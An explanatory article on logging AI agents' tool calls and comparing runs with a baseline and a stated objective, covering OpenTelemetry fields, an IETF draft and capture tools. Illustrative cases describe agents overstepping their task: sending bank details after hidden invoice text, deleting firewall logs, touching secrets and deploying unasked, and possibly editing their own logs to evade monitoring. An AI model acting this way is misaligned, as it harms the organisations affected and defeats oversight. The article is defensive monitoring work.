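# Behavioural telemetry for AI agents: logging action sequences and comparing them with a baseline and a stated objective

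## What agent telemetry is and the two comparisons it serves

Behavioural telemetry for AI agents is the practice of recording each step an agent takes and comparing the record with the agent's normal behaviour and with the task it was given. In engineering, telemetry means measurements that a running system sends out so that people can monitor it remotely. Security teams have compared people and programs with their own past behaviour since the 1980s. Comparing behaviour with a task is newer, and it matters for agents because they receive tasks in ordinary language and work out the steps themselves.

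An *agent* here is a language model that is connected to tools and chooses its own steps towards a task. A tool is any program outside the model that the model can use, such as a file reader, a database or a mail client. Conventional automation uses the same programs, but a developer sets the order of the steps in advance.

Suppose a company's accounts department runs an agent that checks invoices. It has five tools: list invoices, read invoice, read order, write report and send message. On Friday an accountant gives it a task: match this week's invoices from supplier A to their orders and report mismatches. The agent lists the invoices, finds twelve, reads each of them and the order behind it, and writes a report, which makes 26 requests to its tools. (The company is invented, and all numbers about its agent are illustrative.)

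Each of those 26 requests is a *tool call*. Everything from the accountant's request to the finished report is a *run*, which many papers call a "trajectory". The tool calls of a run, in order, form its *action sequence*. An *event* is one logged step with its fields, such as the time, agent, tool and result. A *trace* is the linked record of the whole run, which engineers divide into *spans*, each covering one timed operation.

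*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) formally defines a trace as a sequence of calls (c₁, c₂, …, cₖ) followed by the agent's final reply. Each call contains the name of a tool and its arguments, the values sent with the request. A monitoring system that stores only names would record "read invoice 4471 from supplier B" as "read invoice", so it could not tell one supplier from another.

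Telemetry should also record what the tools send back. *TraceAegis* (2025) treats an agent as a policy, a rule that picks the next action from the overall objective and the history so far. That history is a list (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …) in which each a is an action and each o is what came back from it. Text from an invoice therefore enters the history and can influence the agent's next action much as the accountant's request does. An attacker can exploit this through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads.

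A *baseline* is a statistical description of how an agent, or a group of similar agents, normally behaves. For the invoice agent, an illustrative baseline might record that runs begin with "list invoices", that "read order" nearly always follows "read invoice", and that "send message" occurred in 4 of the last 200 runs. The *stated objective* is the recorded task and limits that a person or system gave the agent for a run. Here the task is to report mismatches, and the limits are supplier A and this week. The *baseline score* is a number for how unusual a run is compared with the baseline. The *objective score* is a number or verdict for how far the run's actions depart from the stated objective.

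### Four runs of the invoice agent

The two comparisons can disagree, as four runs with illustrative numbers show.

| Run | What the agent did | Against the baseline | Against the stated objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Listed the invoices, read twelve from supplier A and their orders, wrote the report | Normal | Within |
| Wrong supplier | Made the same 26 calls in the same order, but three of the twelve invoices came from supplier B | Normal | Outside |
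| Extra request | Did the ordinary work, then sent supplier A a message about the mismatches, because the accountant had asked for one | Unusual | Within |
| Hidden instruction | Read an invoice with hidden text in it, and on the strength of that text sent bank details to an outside address | Unusual | Outside |

In the wrong-supplier run, comparing the log with the baseline would not reveal the error even if the log included the arguments. The agent also checks supplier B's invoices on other days, under other objectives, so checking them is not new behaviour and is wrong here only because it falls outside that Friday's task.

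The extra request and the hidden instruction look similar by tool name, since each adds one call to a tool that the agent rarely uses. A baseline of tool names would flag both. The sentence the accountant added distinguishes them, but the monitoring system needs a record of it. With only the standing task, the system would also count the harmless message as a departure from the objective.

The reason to keep the baseline is that it can catch problems a one-sentence task doesn't mention, even though in the table the stated objective alone catches both bad runs and the baseline adds a false alarm. For example, the accountant set no limit on how often to read an order. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and reads the same order 400 times, every call arguably serves the objective, but somebody should still look at the run. Comparing a run with the objective also requires interpretation (does "report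 mismatches" cover sending the report to a colleague?), whereas counting tool calls doesn't.

Some bad runs would pass both comparisons. Suppose the hidden text tells the agent to list an overcharged invoice as a match. The agent makes its usual 26 calls, all of them about supplier A, and writes a false report. The action sequence fits both the baseline and the stated objective, so someone would find the fraud only by checking the report against the orders.

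### Profiles of users, programs and devices

The comparison with normal behaviour has a long history. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning assumed that a person who breaks into a computer system will use it abnormally, so a program can detect the intrusion by comparing the system's audit records with statistical profiles of past activity. Detection systems in that tradition mostly profiled users, updating each profile as a person's habits slowly changed and treating abrupt changes as suspect.

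In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled programs instead of users. They logged system calls, which are requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. An AI agent's tool calls are similar. They fed 112 test messages to the mail program sendmail, which made over 1.5 million system calls, and recorded in a database which calls followed which within a short window. With a window of six calls, the database had about 1,500 entries. They then counted how many of the call pairs in a new record were missing from the database.

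The method easily distinguished other common programs from sendmail. With the six-call window, about 5% to 32% of their patterns did not match sendmail's. Attacks on sendmail produced fewer mismatches, 4.1% for one exploit and only 0.3% for another. A mail-forwarding loop, which was a configuration error rather than an attack, produced 1.8%, more than the second exploit. A departure from normal is therefore a reason to investigate, but its size is a poor guide to how much harm was done.

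Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that their method ignored the parameters and timing of system calls. They said it would miss an attack that triggers only normal calls, and would very likely miss an intruder using another person's account. They expected the profiles to remain stable because the code of most programs is static and the system calls sit at fixed places in it.

Companies returned to profiling users in the early 2010s. By then, according to IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics*, organisations had recognised that defences at the edge of a network did not stop threats that used legitimate accounts. According to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, the research firm Gartner coined the wider term *user and entity behaviour analytics* (UEBA) in 2015 for products that also monitor servers, routers and other devices.

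Gartner's *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018) describes software that profiles users and machines over time and against groups of peers, then turns departures from those profiles into a risk score, usually from 0 to 100. Two of its cautions also apply to agents. Developers and administrators with wide powers can behave so irregularly that a baseline is little help in judging them. And if a user or a whole peer group is already behaving badly when profiling starts, that behaviour becomes part of the baseline. For example, an invoice agent that had read supplier B's files on every run since its first day would look normal. Comparing the agent's actions with its stated objective avoids this second problem, because the objective does not come from past runs.

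### What agents change

Two vendors of UEBA products now propose to extend the approach to agents. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of Securonix, calls the extension "agent and entity behaviour analytics". A security chief at Exabeam makes a similar argument in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, and adds that monitoring should also compare the sequence of actions with the agent's intended objective, because legitimate actions can combine into a harmful sequence. Both articles are opinion pieces by people with a product to sell, and neither offers measurements, though measurements of how far an agent repeats itself do exist.

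An agent has no fixed code path from task to result. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents on four models through 200 questions, ten times each, for 8,000 runs in total. The agents had only three tools (search, retrieve and finish), yet ten runs on the same question produced on average between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model. These counts somewhat overstate the variation because, as *GraphACM* (2026) points out, an exact-match count treats two sequences as different even if the only difference is one extra action.

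Yagubyan used a more lenient measure that gives partial credit to sequences that nearly agree. Across 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks, the average similarity between repeated runs was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents were less consistent when requests were deliberately underspecified, with a tool-order similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.89 on the other tasks. Most tasks needed only a few calls, and longer runs presumably leave more room to diverge. The models in both studies are also at least a generation behind current ones.

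The two studies suggest that tool order is regular enough to make a baseline useful, but that a rule requiring one exact path would flag many good runs. Tool arguments are harder to interpret. Yagubyan found that variation in them did not predict failure and calls it benign, but that finding is about task completion in simulations with no attacker and no forbidden data. The invoice agent's wrong-supplier run differs from an ordinary run only in its arguments, so an operator who discards arguments as noise loses the only evidence of it.

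An agent can also behave consistently and still be wrong. On 5.5% to 10% of Mehta's questions, depending on the model, the agent followed at most two different paths in ten runs and mostly gave wrong answers. In a baseline built from those runs, the paths that led to wrong answers would count as normal.

An agent that another agent starts for a single subtask may exist for only a minute, which leaves little history from which to build a baseline, whereas an employee may leave years of it. Other agents last much longer. *AI Identity* (2026) describes agent tasks that run for hours or days and pass through several services and organisations without anyone logging in again. Much conventional monitoring begins at login, but a check there gives an operator little information about what happens on the second day of such a task.

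Most organisations treat the non-human identities on their systems as service accounts, which are logins that programs use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against treating agents the same way. Developers create the credentials for service accounts and embed them in configuration files. These credentials are long-lived, carry standing permissions and are never reviewed. An agent adds further complications because it chooses its actions while running, from inputs its developer never saw, and can delegate to other agents.

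Hunt notes that agents may also work on behalf of users and inherit their rights. If the invoice agent uses the accountant's login, the order system logs the accountant's name, and one profile mixes a person's clicks with a machine's calls. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder using somebody else's account, and an agent acting for a user routinely uses somebody else's account with permission.

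Agents have no working hours. Activity at 3 am may be a warning sign in an employee's record, but according to Exabeam it need not be one in an agent's, and an agent may contact dozens of services within seconds as part of a normal workflow. Hunt still lists operation at unusual times among the changes that deserve attention. The two views are compatible if "unusual" means unusual for this agent. If a scheduler starts an invoice agent every Friday at noon, a run on a Tuesday night would stand out. An analyst could learn little from the hour if staff in several time zones started the agent whenever they liked.

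### The joint guidance of May 2026

In May 2026 six national cyber security agencies put versions of both comparisons into official advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian agency wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency of the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In a longer list on monitoring and auditing, they recommend that operators:

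- detect anomalies while agents run, using rules or behavioural baselines, and trigger alerts or pauses;
- flag discrepancies between "stated intentions and observed behaviours";
- watch for goal drift by comparing active objectives with approved baseline specifications before execution.

In the item on goal drift, "baseline" means an approved document, not statistics of past behaviour. The agencies do not define "stated intentions", which could mean the task the accountant gave or the agent's own announcement of what it is about to do. A monitor would compare actions with the task under the first reading and with the announcement under the second. An agent that announces it will read supplier B's invoices, and then does so, has acted as announced but still left its task. Comparing actions with announcements can expose an agent that misreports its own work, a risk the agencies discuss under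 deceptive behaviour, but it cannot replace a comparison with the task.

The check before execution also covers who may state an objective, which the invoice example leaves open. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. A monitor that compares actions with the request would pass the run, because deleting the logs was part of the request. A monitor that first compares the request with an approved specification would have grounds to stop the run before any tool call. For the invoice agent, the same check would determine whether an accountant may add a message to the supplier.

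In a scenario similar to the invoice agent's, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action carries a trusted identity. Permission checks alone would not help, since the agent had permission for everything it did.

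All of this is guidance, and the agencies report no test of whether it works. They give no detection or false-alarm rates for any of the three measures, and they do not explain how to build a behavioural baseline or how large a discrepancy should count. They acknowledge that an agent can respond to identical prompts with different actions, which complicates any baseline. They also say that gaps in existing ways of evaluating agent security make reliable validation "nearly impossible". In the meantime, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An invoice agent with access to bank details and a tool for sending messages arguably already exceeds that limit.

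## Choosing what to log

In the agencies' procurement scenario, the audit logs looked legitimate because every action carried a trusted identity. To notice a run like that, an operator needs each event to record more than who acted and whether they had permission. The fields below help an operator compare a run with both the baseline and the stated objective.

| Field | Question it helps an analyst answer |
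|---|---|
| Agent identity and version | Which agent acted, and which baseline applies to it? |
| Delegator | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Stated objective and its later changes | What was the agent's task at that moment? |
| Model, prompt and tool versions | Had anything changed since the baseline? |
| Tool name, arguments and result | What did the agent do, to what, and what came back? |
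| Data source and destination | Where did the data come from, and where did they go? |
| Memory reads and writes | Did an earlier run influence this one? |
| Approvals, refusals and policy decisions | Who or what allowed or blocked the step? |
| Time, order and parent event | When did the step happen, and what led to it? |

The log should record the agent and its delegator in separate fields so that an analyst can tell an agent using an accountant's login from the accountant. When the delegator is a scheduler or another agent, the log should name both that immediate delegator and the person at the start of the chain. Otherwise, the analyst can trace the action only to another program.

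The objective field should hold the delegator's own words, plus any limits as separate values that a program can compare, such as "supplier A" and a range of dates. The program that receives the accountant's request should write this field. If the agent writes it, a misreading of the task will affect both the recorded objective and the actions, and hidden text in an invoice could cause the agent to record a wider task. Each later change needs a version number, time and author.

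Logging versions matters because a new model or prompt can suddenly change an agent's behaviour without anything being wrong. To detect a changed prompt, an operator can store just a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Fingerprints also work for tool descriptions, which the model reads when it chooses a tool.

The log should contain the destination that a tool actually used, because the agent's argument alone can mislead. For example, the agent might ask the mail client to write to "supplier A, accounts" after somebody has changed that entry in the address book. The argument would look right, but the message would go to a stranger's address.

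Memory here means notes that an agent stores in one run and reads in another. For example, hidden text in Monday's invoice might lead the agent to note that supplier C's invoices always match. On Friday, the agent reads the note and skips checking for a match. Friday's trace doesn't contain the hidden text, so an analyst can find the cause only if the log links the note to the run in which the agent wrote it.

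Refused calls are easy to leave out of a log because they never ran. But if a policy blocks the agent from sending bank details to an outside address, the blocked attempt is the best evidence in the run that something went wrong, and a log of only completed calls would look ordinary. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a gateway (a program that model and tool calls pass through) that logs the identity behind each tool call and a status such as "completed", "error" or "denied by policy". Logging which rule or person made the decision is also useful.

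An agent can make several calls within a second, so timestamps alone may not give the order of events, and each event should also have a sequence number. Recording an event's parent, the step that led to it, matters most when an agent works on several things at once or starts other agents.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they request a tool, and an operator can log that text if the provider returns it. If the log of the wrong-supplier run included the sentence "supplier B bought supplier A in March, so its invoices belong here", the analyst would have a specific claim to check instead of three unexplained reads. The claim might be true, which would mean the accountant had described her task too narrowly.

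The model's reasoning cannot replace a record of actions, though, because the model being monitored wrote it. The program that runs a tool can record that the tool ran, whereas the reasoning gives only the model's account of what it is about to do. That account may be incomplete, mistaken or influenced by hidden instructions the agent has just read.

A model's reasoning may also be missing from the log. Wang (2026) stresses in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that trace spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. Reasoning should therefore be an optional field, and a monitor should be able to compute both the baseline and objective scores without it.

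### The OpenTelemetry conventions

*OpenTelemetry* is an open-source project that maintains common formats for telemetry, so that a program can send its measurements to many monitoring products. Its *semantic conventions* are agreed names for the fields, and those for generative AI begin with `gen_ai`.

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the trace of a coding assistant. At the top is one `invoke_agent` span. Beneath it are a `chat` span for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The invoice agent's ordinary run would have 26 `execute_tool` spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out the main fields, which engineers call attributes:

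- **`invoke_agent`** carries `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name` and `gen_ai.agent.version`, with `gen_ai.conversation.id` to link messages in one conversation and `gen_ai.data_source.id` for a data source.
- **`chat`** carries `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` (the model requested and the model that answered), `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`, and `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`, which shows why the model stopped.
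- **`execute_tool`** records one tool call. Its arguments and result are optional extras.

All three use `gen_ai.operation.name` to show which kind of step they record. The conventions require the agent's name and version only when they are available, so a library that has no version to report can leave the field out. An operator who wants a separate baseline for each version has to make sure that the application supplies the version. The `server.address` field is also easy to misread, because it holds the address of the AI service, not the destination of any data the agent sent.

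If a `chat` span's finish reason is a tool call but no `execute_tool` span follows, either something blocked the call or the log is incomplete.

Token counts need to be made consistent before they go into a baseline, because providers count tokens, the text fragments a model reads or writes, differently. According to Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, OpenAI's input count includes tokens cached from earlier requests, while Anthropic's leaves them out. The OpenTelemetry convention is to include them. If an operator logs each provider's count unchanged, a switch of provider can look like a sudden change in how much the agent reads.

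Holloran also notes that one model-call span should cover any automatic retries. That rule would be risky for tools that affect the outside world. If "send message" times out and the client tries again, supplier A may receive two messages while the log shows one. The log should record each attempt to call such a tool as a separate event.

#### Content is opt-in

By default, according to *Inside the LLM Call*, the telemetry contains only metadata such as model names, token counts and durations. Operators have to switch on content capture to get the following:

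- the messages sent to the model, in `gen_ai.input.messages`, which include earlier tool calls and their results;
- the model's replies, in `gen_ai.output.messages`;
- the system instructions, in `gen_ai.system_instructions`;
- the definitions of the available tools, in `gen_ai.tool.definitions`;
- the arguments and results of tool calls.

The project's reason is that this material can be sensitive, but leaving out the arguments hides the wrong-supplier run completely. In Visual Studio Code's Copilot, the assistant in the example, a single setting turns on logging of full prompts, tool arguments and tool results together, so an operator who wants to log the supplier's name but not the text of every invoice would need a filter. OpenTelemetry allows libraries to filter or shorten messages but does not require them to.

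#### Whether the conventions are stable

Secondary reports in 2026 disagree about whether OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still experimental. CallSphere's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions for AI Agents in 2026* (2026), a vendor's post, states that they "exited experimental for client spans" early in the year, but the project's own pages don't support that. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* has the status "Development" and says the project will provide an updated transition plan before it marks anything as stable. Some of the confusion may come from a few fields in the tables that are labelled "Stable", but these are general fields such as `error.type`.

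The project has since moved the conventions to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release in the new repository on 21 August. In December, Holloran reported that everything in it still had the "Development" label.

The label has practical consequences. A later version of OpenTelemetry's agent page splits `invoke_agent` into one span for remote agents and another for agents in the same process. The remote span no longer lists `gen_ai.response.model`. Wang's summary of the current conventions includes memory and planning operations that the earlier pages don't list. Holloran uses `cache_write` in a field name where the earlier pages use `cache_creation`.

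The project also says existing libraries should keep sending their old field names unless the user opts in to the new ones, so two agents in one company can log the same step under different names. A monitor that doesn't account for this could flag a software update as a change in behaviour. Operators should pin the version they use and record it with the events.

Companies have adopted the format anyway. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October 2026.

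#### What the conventions leave out

OpenTelemetry's agent spans appear to have no dedicated field for who authorised the agent, within what limits, or for what objective. When comparing a run with its objective, this is a more serious problem than the changing names. The closest field, `gen_ai.agent.description`, holds a general description of the agent, such as OpenTelemetry's example, "Helps with math problems". For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be "checks invoices" rather than Friday's task.

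The trace may well contain the task, as a message in `gen_ai.input.messages` or as part of `gen_ai.system_instructions`, but both attributes are opt-in. Even if they are logged, a monitor would have to pick out the sentence that counts as the objective from a history that also contains the text of twelve invoices. The conventions label each message with a role, so the accountant's request would appear under "user" and an invoice under "tool". These labels help separate the two unless another program pastes an invoice into the user's message.

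The planning operation doesn't fill the gap either, because a plan comes from the agent and not from the accountant.

Wang describes a standard event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, for recording a score, label and explanation that another program produced. An operator could use it to store the score for how well the agent's actions match the objective. The objective itself, its limits and its author need custom fields, which Wang advises adding alongside the standard ones.

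### The Agent Event Behaviour Analysis draft

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an event format designed from the start for behavioural monitoring. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Raza Sharif of the vendor CyberSecAI submitted it as an individual, and version 01 is dated 26 August 2026. It has no standing as an IETF standard. The IETF's entry for the first version lists no publication stream or intended status, and the draft carries the usual notice to cite it only as "work in progress".

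Each event has ten mandatory fields:

- the version of the format;
- an identifier for the event;
- an identifier for the agent;
- an identifier for the host, the environment in which the agent runs;
- a timestamp in whole seconds;
- a sequence number that rises with each of the agent's events;
- a fingerprint of the agent's previous event;
- the event type;
- a category;
- a payload with details that depend on the type.

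The host or the agent also signs every event, so that others can detect forgery.

The eight categories are identity, tool, payment, skill, delegation, deployment, compliance and custom. Deployment events are particularly useful for a baseline because they record new code, updated dependencies and changes of model. Under Sharif's rule, an abrupt shift in behaviour should raise a signal if no signed deployment event precedes it. If the invoice agent starts reading each order twice on the day its operator installs a new model, the logged model change is a likely explanation.

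The draft's sample event is a payment. Its payload includes the tool's name, the amount, the currency, a coded identifier for the recipient, the duration and the outcome "allowed". The sample therefore includes arguments and a policy decision, which an OpenTelemetry trace with default settings would lack. The recipient is coded because Sharif wants operators to keep personal data out of events where a code is enough to match one event with another. A monitor can still detect a new recipient from the code alone.

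The draft gives delegation its own category, with events for starting a child agent and for issuing and using delegated authority. Sharif requires that a child's permitted scope never exceed its parent's, and that the analysis software raise an alert if the child's scope is broader. But the draft doesn't define the fields of a delegation event, so each implementer has to decide how to record a scope, and two vendors who follow the draft could record scopes in ways that can't be compared.

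Like the OpenTelemetry conventions, the draft has no field for the stated objective. None of its ten mandatory fields identifies the run or the parent event. The fingerprint links each event to the agent's previous event, even if that event belongs to another run. If the invoice agent checks supplier A for one accountant and supplier B for another at the same time, the events of both runs form a single chain, and an analyst could not reliably separate them without an extra field in the payload. An operator can add such fields and the objective to the payload, but these additions would not be part of a shared format.

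The draft contains no test results either. Its worked example of a payment attack uses made-up figures, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how well the format helps with detection.

### One event from the invoice agent

The following event comes from the extra-request run, in which the accountant adds a request for a message while the agent is already working. The event records the agent sending that message. The names and values are illustrative, and the layout is not taken from OpenTelemetry or Sharif.

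```json
{
  "event_id": "ev-56",
  "run_id": "run-2207",
  "parent_event_id": "ev-55",
  "sequence": 56,
  "started_at": "2026-10-02 12:09:41.318 UTC",
  "ended_at": "2026-10-02 12:09:41.902 UTC",
  "agent": { "id": "invoice-checker", "version": "3.2" },
  "delegated_by": "accountant-07",
  "objective": {
    "version": 2,
    "text": "Match this week's invoices from supplier A to their orders and report mismatches. Send supplier A a message about the mismatches.",
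    "limits": {
      "suppliers": ["A"],
      "invoice_dates": ["2026-09-28", "2026-10-02"],
      "message_recipients": ["supplier A"]
    },
    "changed_by": "accountant-07",
    "changed_at": "2026-10-02 12:06:10 UTC"
  },
  "versions": {
    "model_requested": "model-x",
    "model_answered": "model-x-0915",
    "prompt_fingerprint": "9c41e7",
    "tool": "1.4",
    "event_format": "0.3"
  },
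  "tool": {
    "name": "send_message",
    "arguments": { "to": "supplier A, accounts", "body_characters": 412 },
    "result": "sent"
  },
  "data": {
    "source": "report-2207",
    "destination": { "address_id": "addr-118", "on_file_for": "supplier A" }
  },
  "memory": { "read": [], "written": [] },
  "decision": { "outcome": "allowed", "rule": "known-suppliers-only" },
  "reasoning": null
}
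```

The event's parent is the model call that requested the message. In an OpenTelemetry trace, both would instead be children of the `invoke_agent` span. The event contains the message's length but not its text, and a code in place of the supplier's address. To save space, an operator would probably store the objective once per run and repeat only its version number in each event.

In the hidden-instruction run, the corresponding event would have the same tool name but version 1 of the objective, an empty list of permitted recipients and a destination that isn't on file for anyone. These events would be enough for an analyst to tell the two messages apart without reading them.

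### Three levels of logging

Operators rarely log every field in full, because content takes up storage and often includes personal data. The table compares three levels of logging on the four runs of the invoice agent, with the objective and its limits recorded at every level.

| Level | Ordinary | Wrong supplier | Extra request | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and times only | Looks normal | Missed, because the calls have the same names in the same order | Unusual message, but the objective allows one; recipient unknown | Revealed as a message nobody requested; recipient unknown |
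| Plus arguments and destinations | Confirmed as supplier A only | Revealed by the three invoices from supplier B | Confirmed, because the message went to supplier A | Revealed, with the outside address |
| Plus full content | Report can be checked against the orders | Revealed, perhaps with the text that misled the agent | Wording of the message can be checked too | Revealed, with the bank details and the hidden text that caused it |

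If the log records only action names and times, the monitor catches the hidden instruction because the accountant had not requested a message that day. If she had requested one, and the agent had sent a single message to the attacker instead of supplier A, the log would have looked normal.

"Arguments" in the middle level means short values such as invoice numbers, amounts and addresses. The body of a message is technically an argument too, but it belongs with full content. The operator has to make this distinction separately for every tool, because the parameters of tool calls have a different structure every time, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). Sometimes the important value appears only in the result. If "read invoice" takes only an invoice number, the operator has to copy the supplier's name from the result into the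 event, or the wrong-supplier run goes unnoticed again.

The middle level is the sensible default for the invoice agent because it is enough to detect both bad runs. It also takes the most work to set up, because somebody has to choose the right values to log for each tool. OpenTelemetry's default settings give roughly the first level, and Copilot's single content setting gives roughly the third.

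Logging full content mostly helps to explain a run that the monitor has already flagged. The exception is the run with the false report, which passes both comparisons. Only a full-content log would contain the invoice, the order and the report, which a person or a program could then check against each other.

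## Capturing the events and protecting the record

An operator can capture events inside the agent framework, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, through hooks on the user's machine, or in the operating system. Each place captures different actions and exposes the log to different people.

| Capture point | Records well | Misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The task, model calls, tool choices and links between steps | What a program does after the agent starts it | The agent's developers, and an agent that can change its own code or settings |
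| Gateway | Every call that passes through, with its destination and any refusal | Calls that take another route | The gateway's administrators |
| Hooks on the user's machine | Prompts, tool use, commands, file edits and approvals, if the agent program exposes them | What a command does once it is running | Anyone with the user's rights on the machine, often including the agent |
| Operating system | Processes, files and network connections, including those of child programs | The task, unless something else supplies it, and work on other machines | The machine's administrators, and an intruder who gains their rights |

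Events are easiest to capture in the framework, the library that runs the agent's loop of model calls and tool calls, because it already holds the task and the conversation. Several coding agents produce this telemetry without extra work. Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot all emit OpenTelemetry data on tool calls, API requests and approvals, according to AWS's *Coding Agent Insights*. But if an agent runs a script, the framework may log only that the script succeeded, not which files it opened.

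A gateway usually runs on a separate machine, out of the agent's reach. It would suit the invoice agent, whose five tools all run on company servers, if the network blocks direct connections to those tools. It suits a coding agent on a laptop less well, because that agent can read files and run commands without going through the gateway.

### Hooks and Agent Beacon

A hook is a small program that an agent application runs at a fixed moment. The monitoring tool OpenLIT installs hooks for Claude Code that run at the start and end of a session, when the user submits a prompt, before and after each tool use, and when the agent or a sub-agent stops. A hook that runs before a tool use can record the request even if something then blocks it.

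Agent Beacon, an open-source program from Asymptote Labs, combines hooks with the agents' own telemetry. According to Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon*, the program first looks for supported agents on the machine. It sets Claude Code and Codex to send OpenTelemetry data to a local collector and installs hooks in Cursor, another coding agent. The collector converts everything into one event format and writes it to a local log, which a company can forward to its security monitoring system.

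In *Introducing Beacon*, Justin D'Souza, the chief executive of Asymptote Labs, gives a hypothetical example in which a developer asks a coding agent to update one unit test. The machine's ordinary logs show a search, a change to the test, a read of a file that holds secrets, a change to production settings and a deployment command. Beacon's record puts the developer's request above the same events, so an analyst can tell that most of them had nothing to do with the task. It also marks the deployment command "Approval: none recorded".

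That entry could mean that nobody approved the deployment, or that somebody did and Beacon failed to record it, since Beacon captures Cursor's approvals only where Cursor exposes them. Beacon also doesn't monitor processes, collect shell history or attribute most credential use. An agent running under the user's account could probably edit the local log, so the forwarded copy is safer to rely on.

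### AgentSight and the operating system

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) captures events with eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It collects two streams. One is the text that the agent exchanges with its model, which AgentSight reads unencrypted at the encryption library. The other is kernel events such as new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

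AgentSight then uses three clues to link a model's reply to what happened on the machine:

- **Process lineage.** If the agent starts a shell and the shell starts a compiler, the compiler's actions belong to the agent.
- **Time.** An action within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply may be a result of it.
- **Matching arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in a later system call.

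Suppose a model's reply includes a command to run `build.sh`. The script's name and the timing link the new shell to that reply, and process lineage links the files the compiler opens to the shell. A second model then checks the linked record for actions that do not fit the agent's goal.

In one test, an agent building a software project came across a hidden instruction and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score. This was a single planted attack, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the second model raises false alarms on ordinary runs.

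The claim that the three clues together "definitively" establish cause is too strong. If two sub-agents in one process run the same command within half a second, either model reply could have caused it. If a script opens a file ten minutes later, that event falls outside the time window, and only lineage can link it to a reply.

Operating-system capture would add little for the invoice agent, because reading an invoice on another server would show up only as a network connection. This kind of capture is much more useful for agents that run commands.

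### Rebuilding a run from scattered events

The framework, the gateway, the order system and the mail server each log events from Friday's run. To link these events, the program that receives the accountant's request creates a trace identifier and sends it with every later request, and each system copies it into its log. An analyst can then search for the identifier instead of guessing from the events' times which ones belong together. If a tool drops the identifier, the analyst has to rely on clues like those AgentSight uses.

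A sub-agent needs its own identifier and its parent's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record with identifiers for the workflow, the current task and the task that called it, plus the identities of both agents. The coordinating agent's trace should contain these details for each action a sub-agent takes. *SARC* (2026) warns that a summary such as "the agent decided X" doesn't show whether the agent made the decision itself or delegated it.

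Even a complete trace may not show whose request authorised an action. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) formalise authorisation as a relation that pairs each logged event with the delegation it ran under. A delegation is a grant of authority from a user or service to an agent. If no field records these pairings, at least two different sets of pairings fit the same log.

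Their worked example is faulty because the two assignments it contrasts are identical, but the invoice agent can illustrate the point. Suppose two accountants give the agent tasks at the same time, it handles both in one session, and it sends supplier A a message. If only one accountant asked for a message, the log doesn't show which one.

The proof follows almost directly from the assumption that nothing in the log records the delegation, so the remedy is to record it. Mishra and Sharad, of the monitoring company Splunk, have a gateway attach a delegation identifier to each call as it happens. They explain that a session identifier is a poor substitute because sub-agents open their own sessions, retries can create several sessions for one delegation, and the identifier does not show that one delegation came from another.

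Parallel steps on different machines are hard to put in order, because the machines' clocks can disagree by more than the time between two steps. An analyst can start with parent links, because a request must precede its result, then use sequence numbers to order each agent's events. Timestamps can place the rest approximately. If an agent read two orders in parallel, the analyst may not be able to tell which it read first, which rarely matters. But in the hidden-instruction run, the analyst must establish that the agent read the invoice before it sent the bank details.

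Missing events leave traces, such as a skipped sequence number, a request without a result or a sub-agent that starts and never stops. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a harder case. A log shows that an agent queried customer records and sent an email, but omits that a policy had blocked its first attempt and a person had approved the second. An auditor could not tell whether the agent had worked normally or got around the policy.

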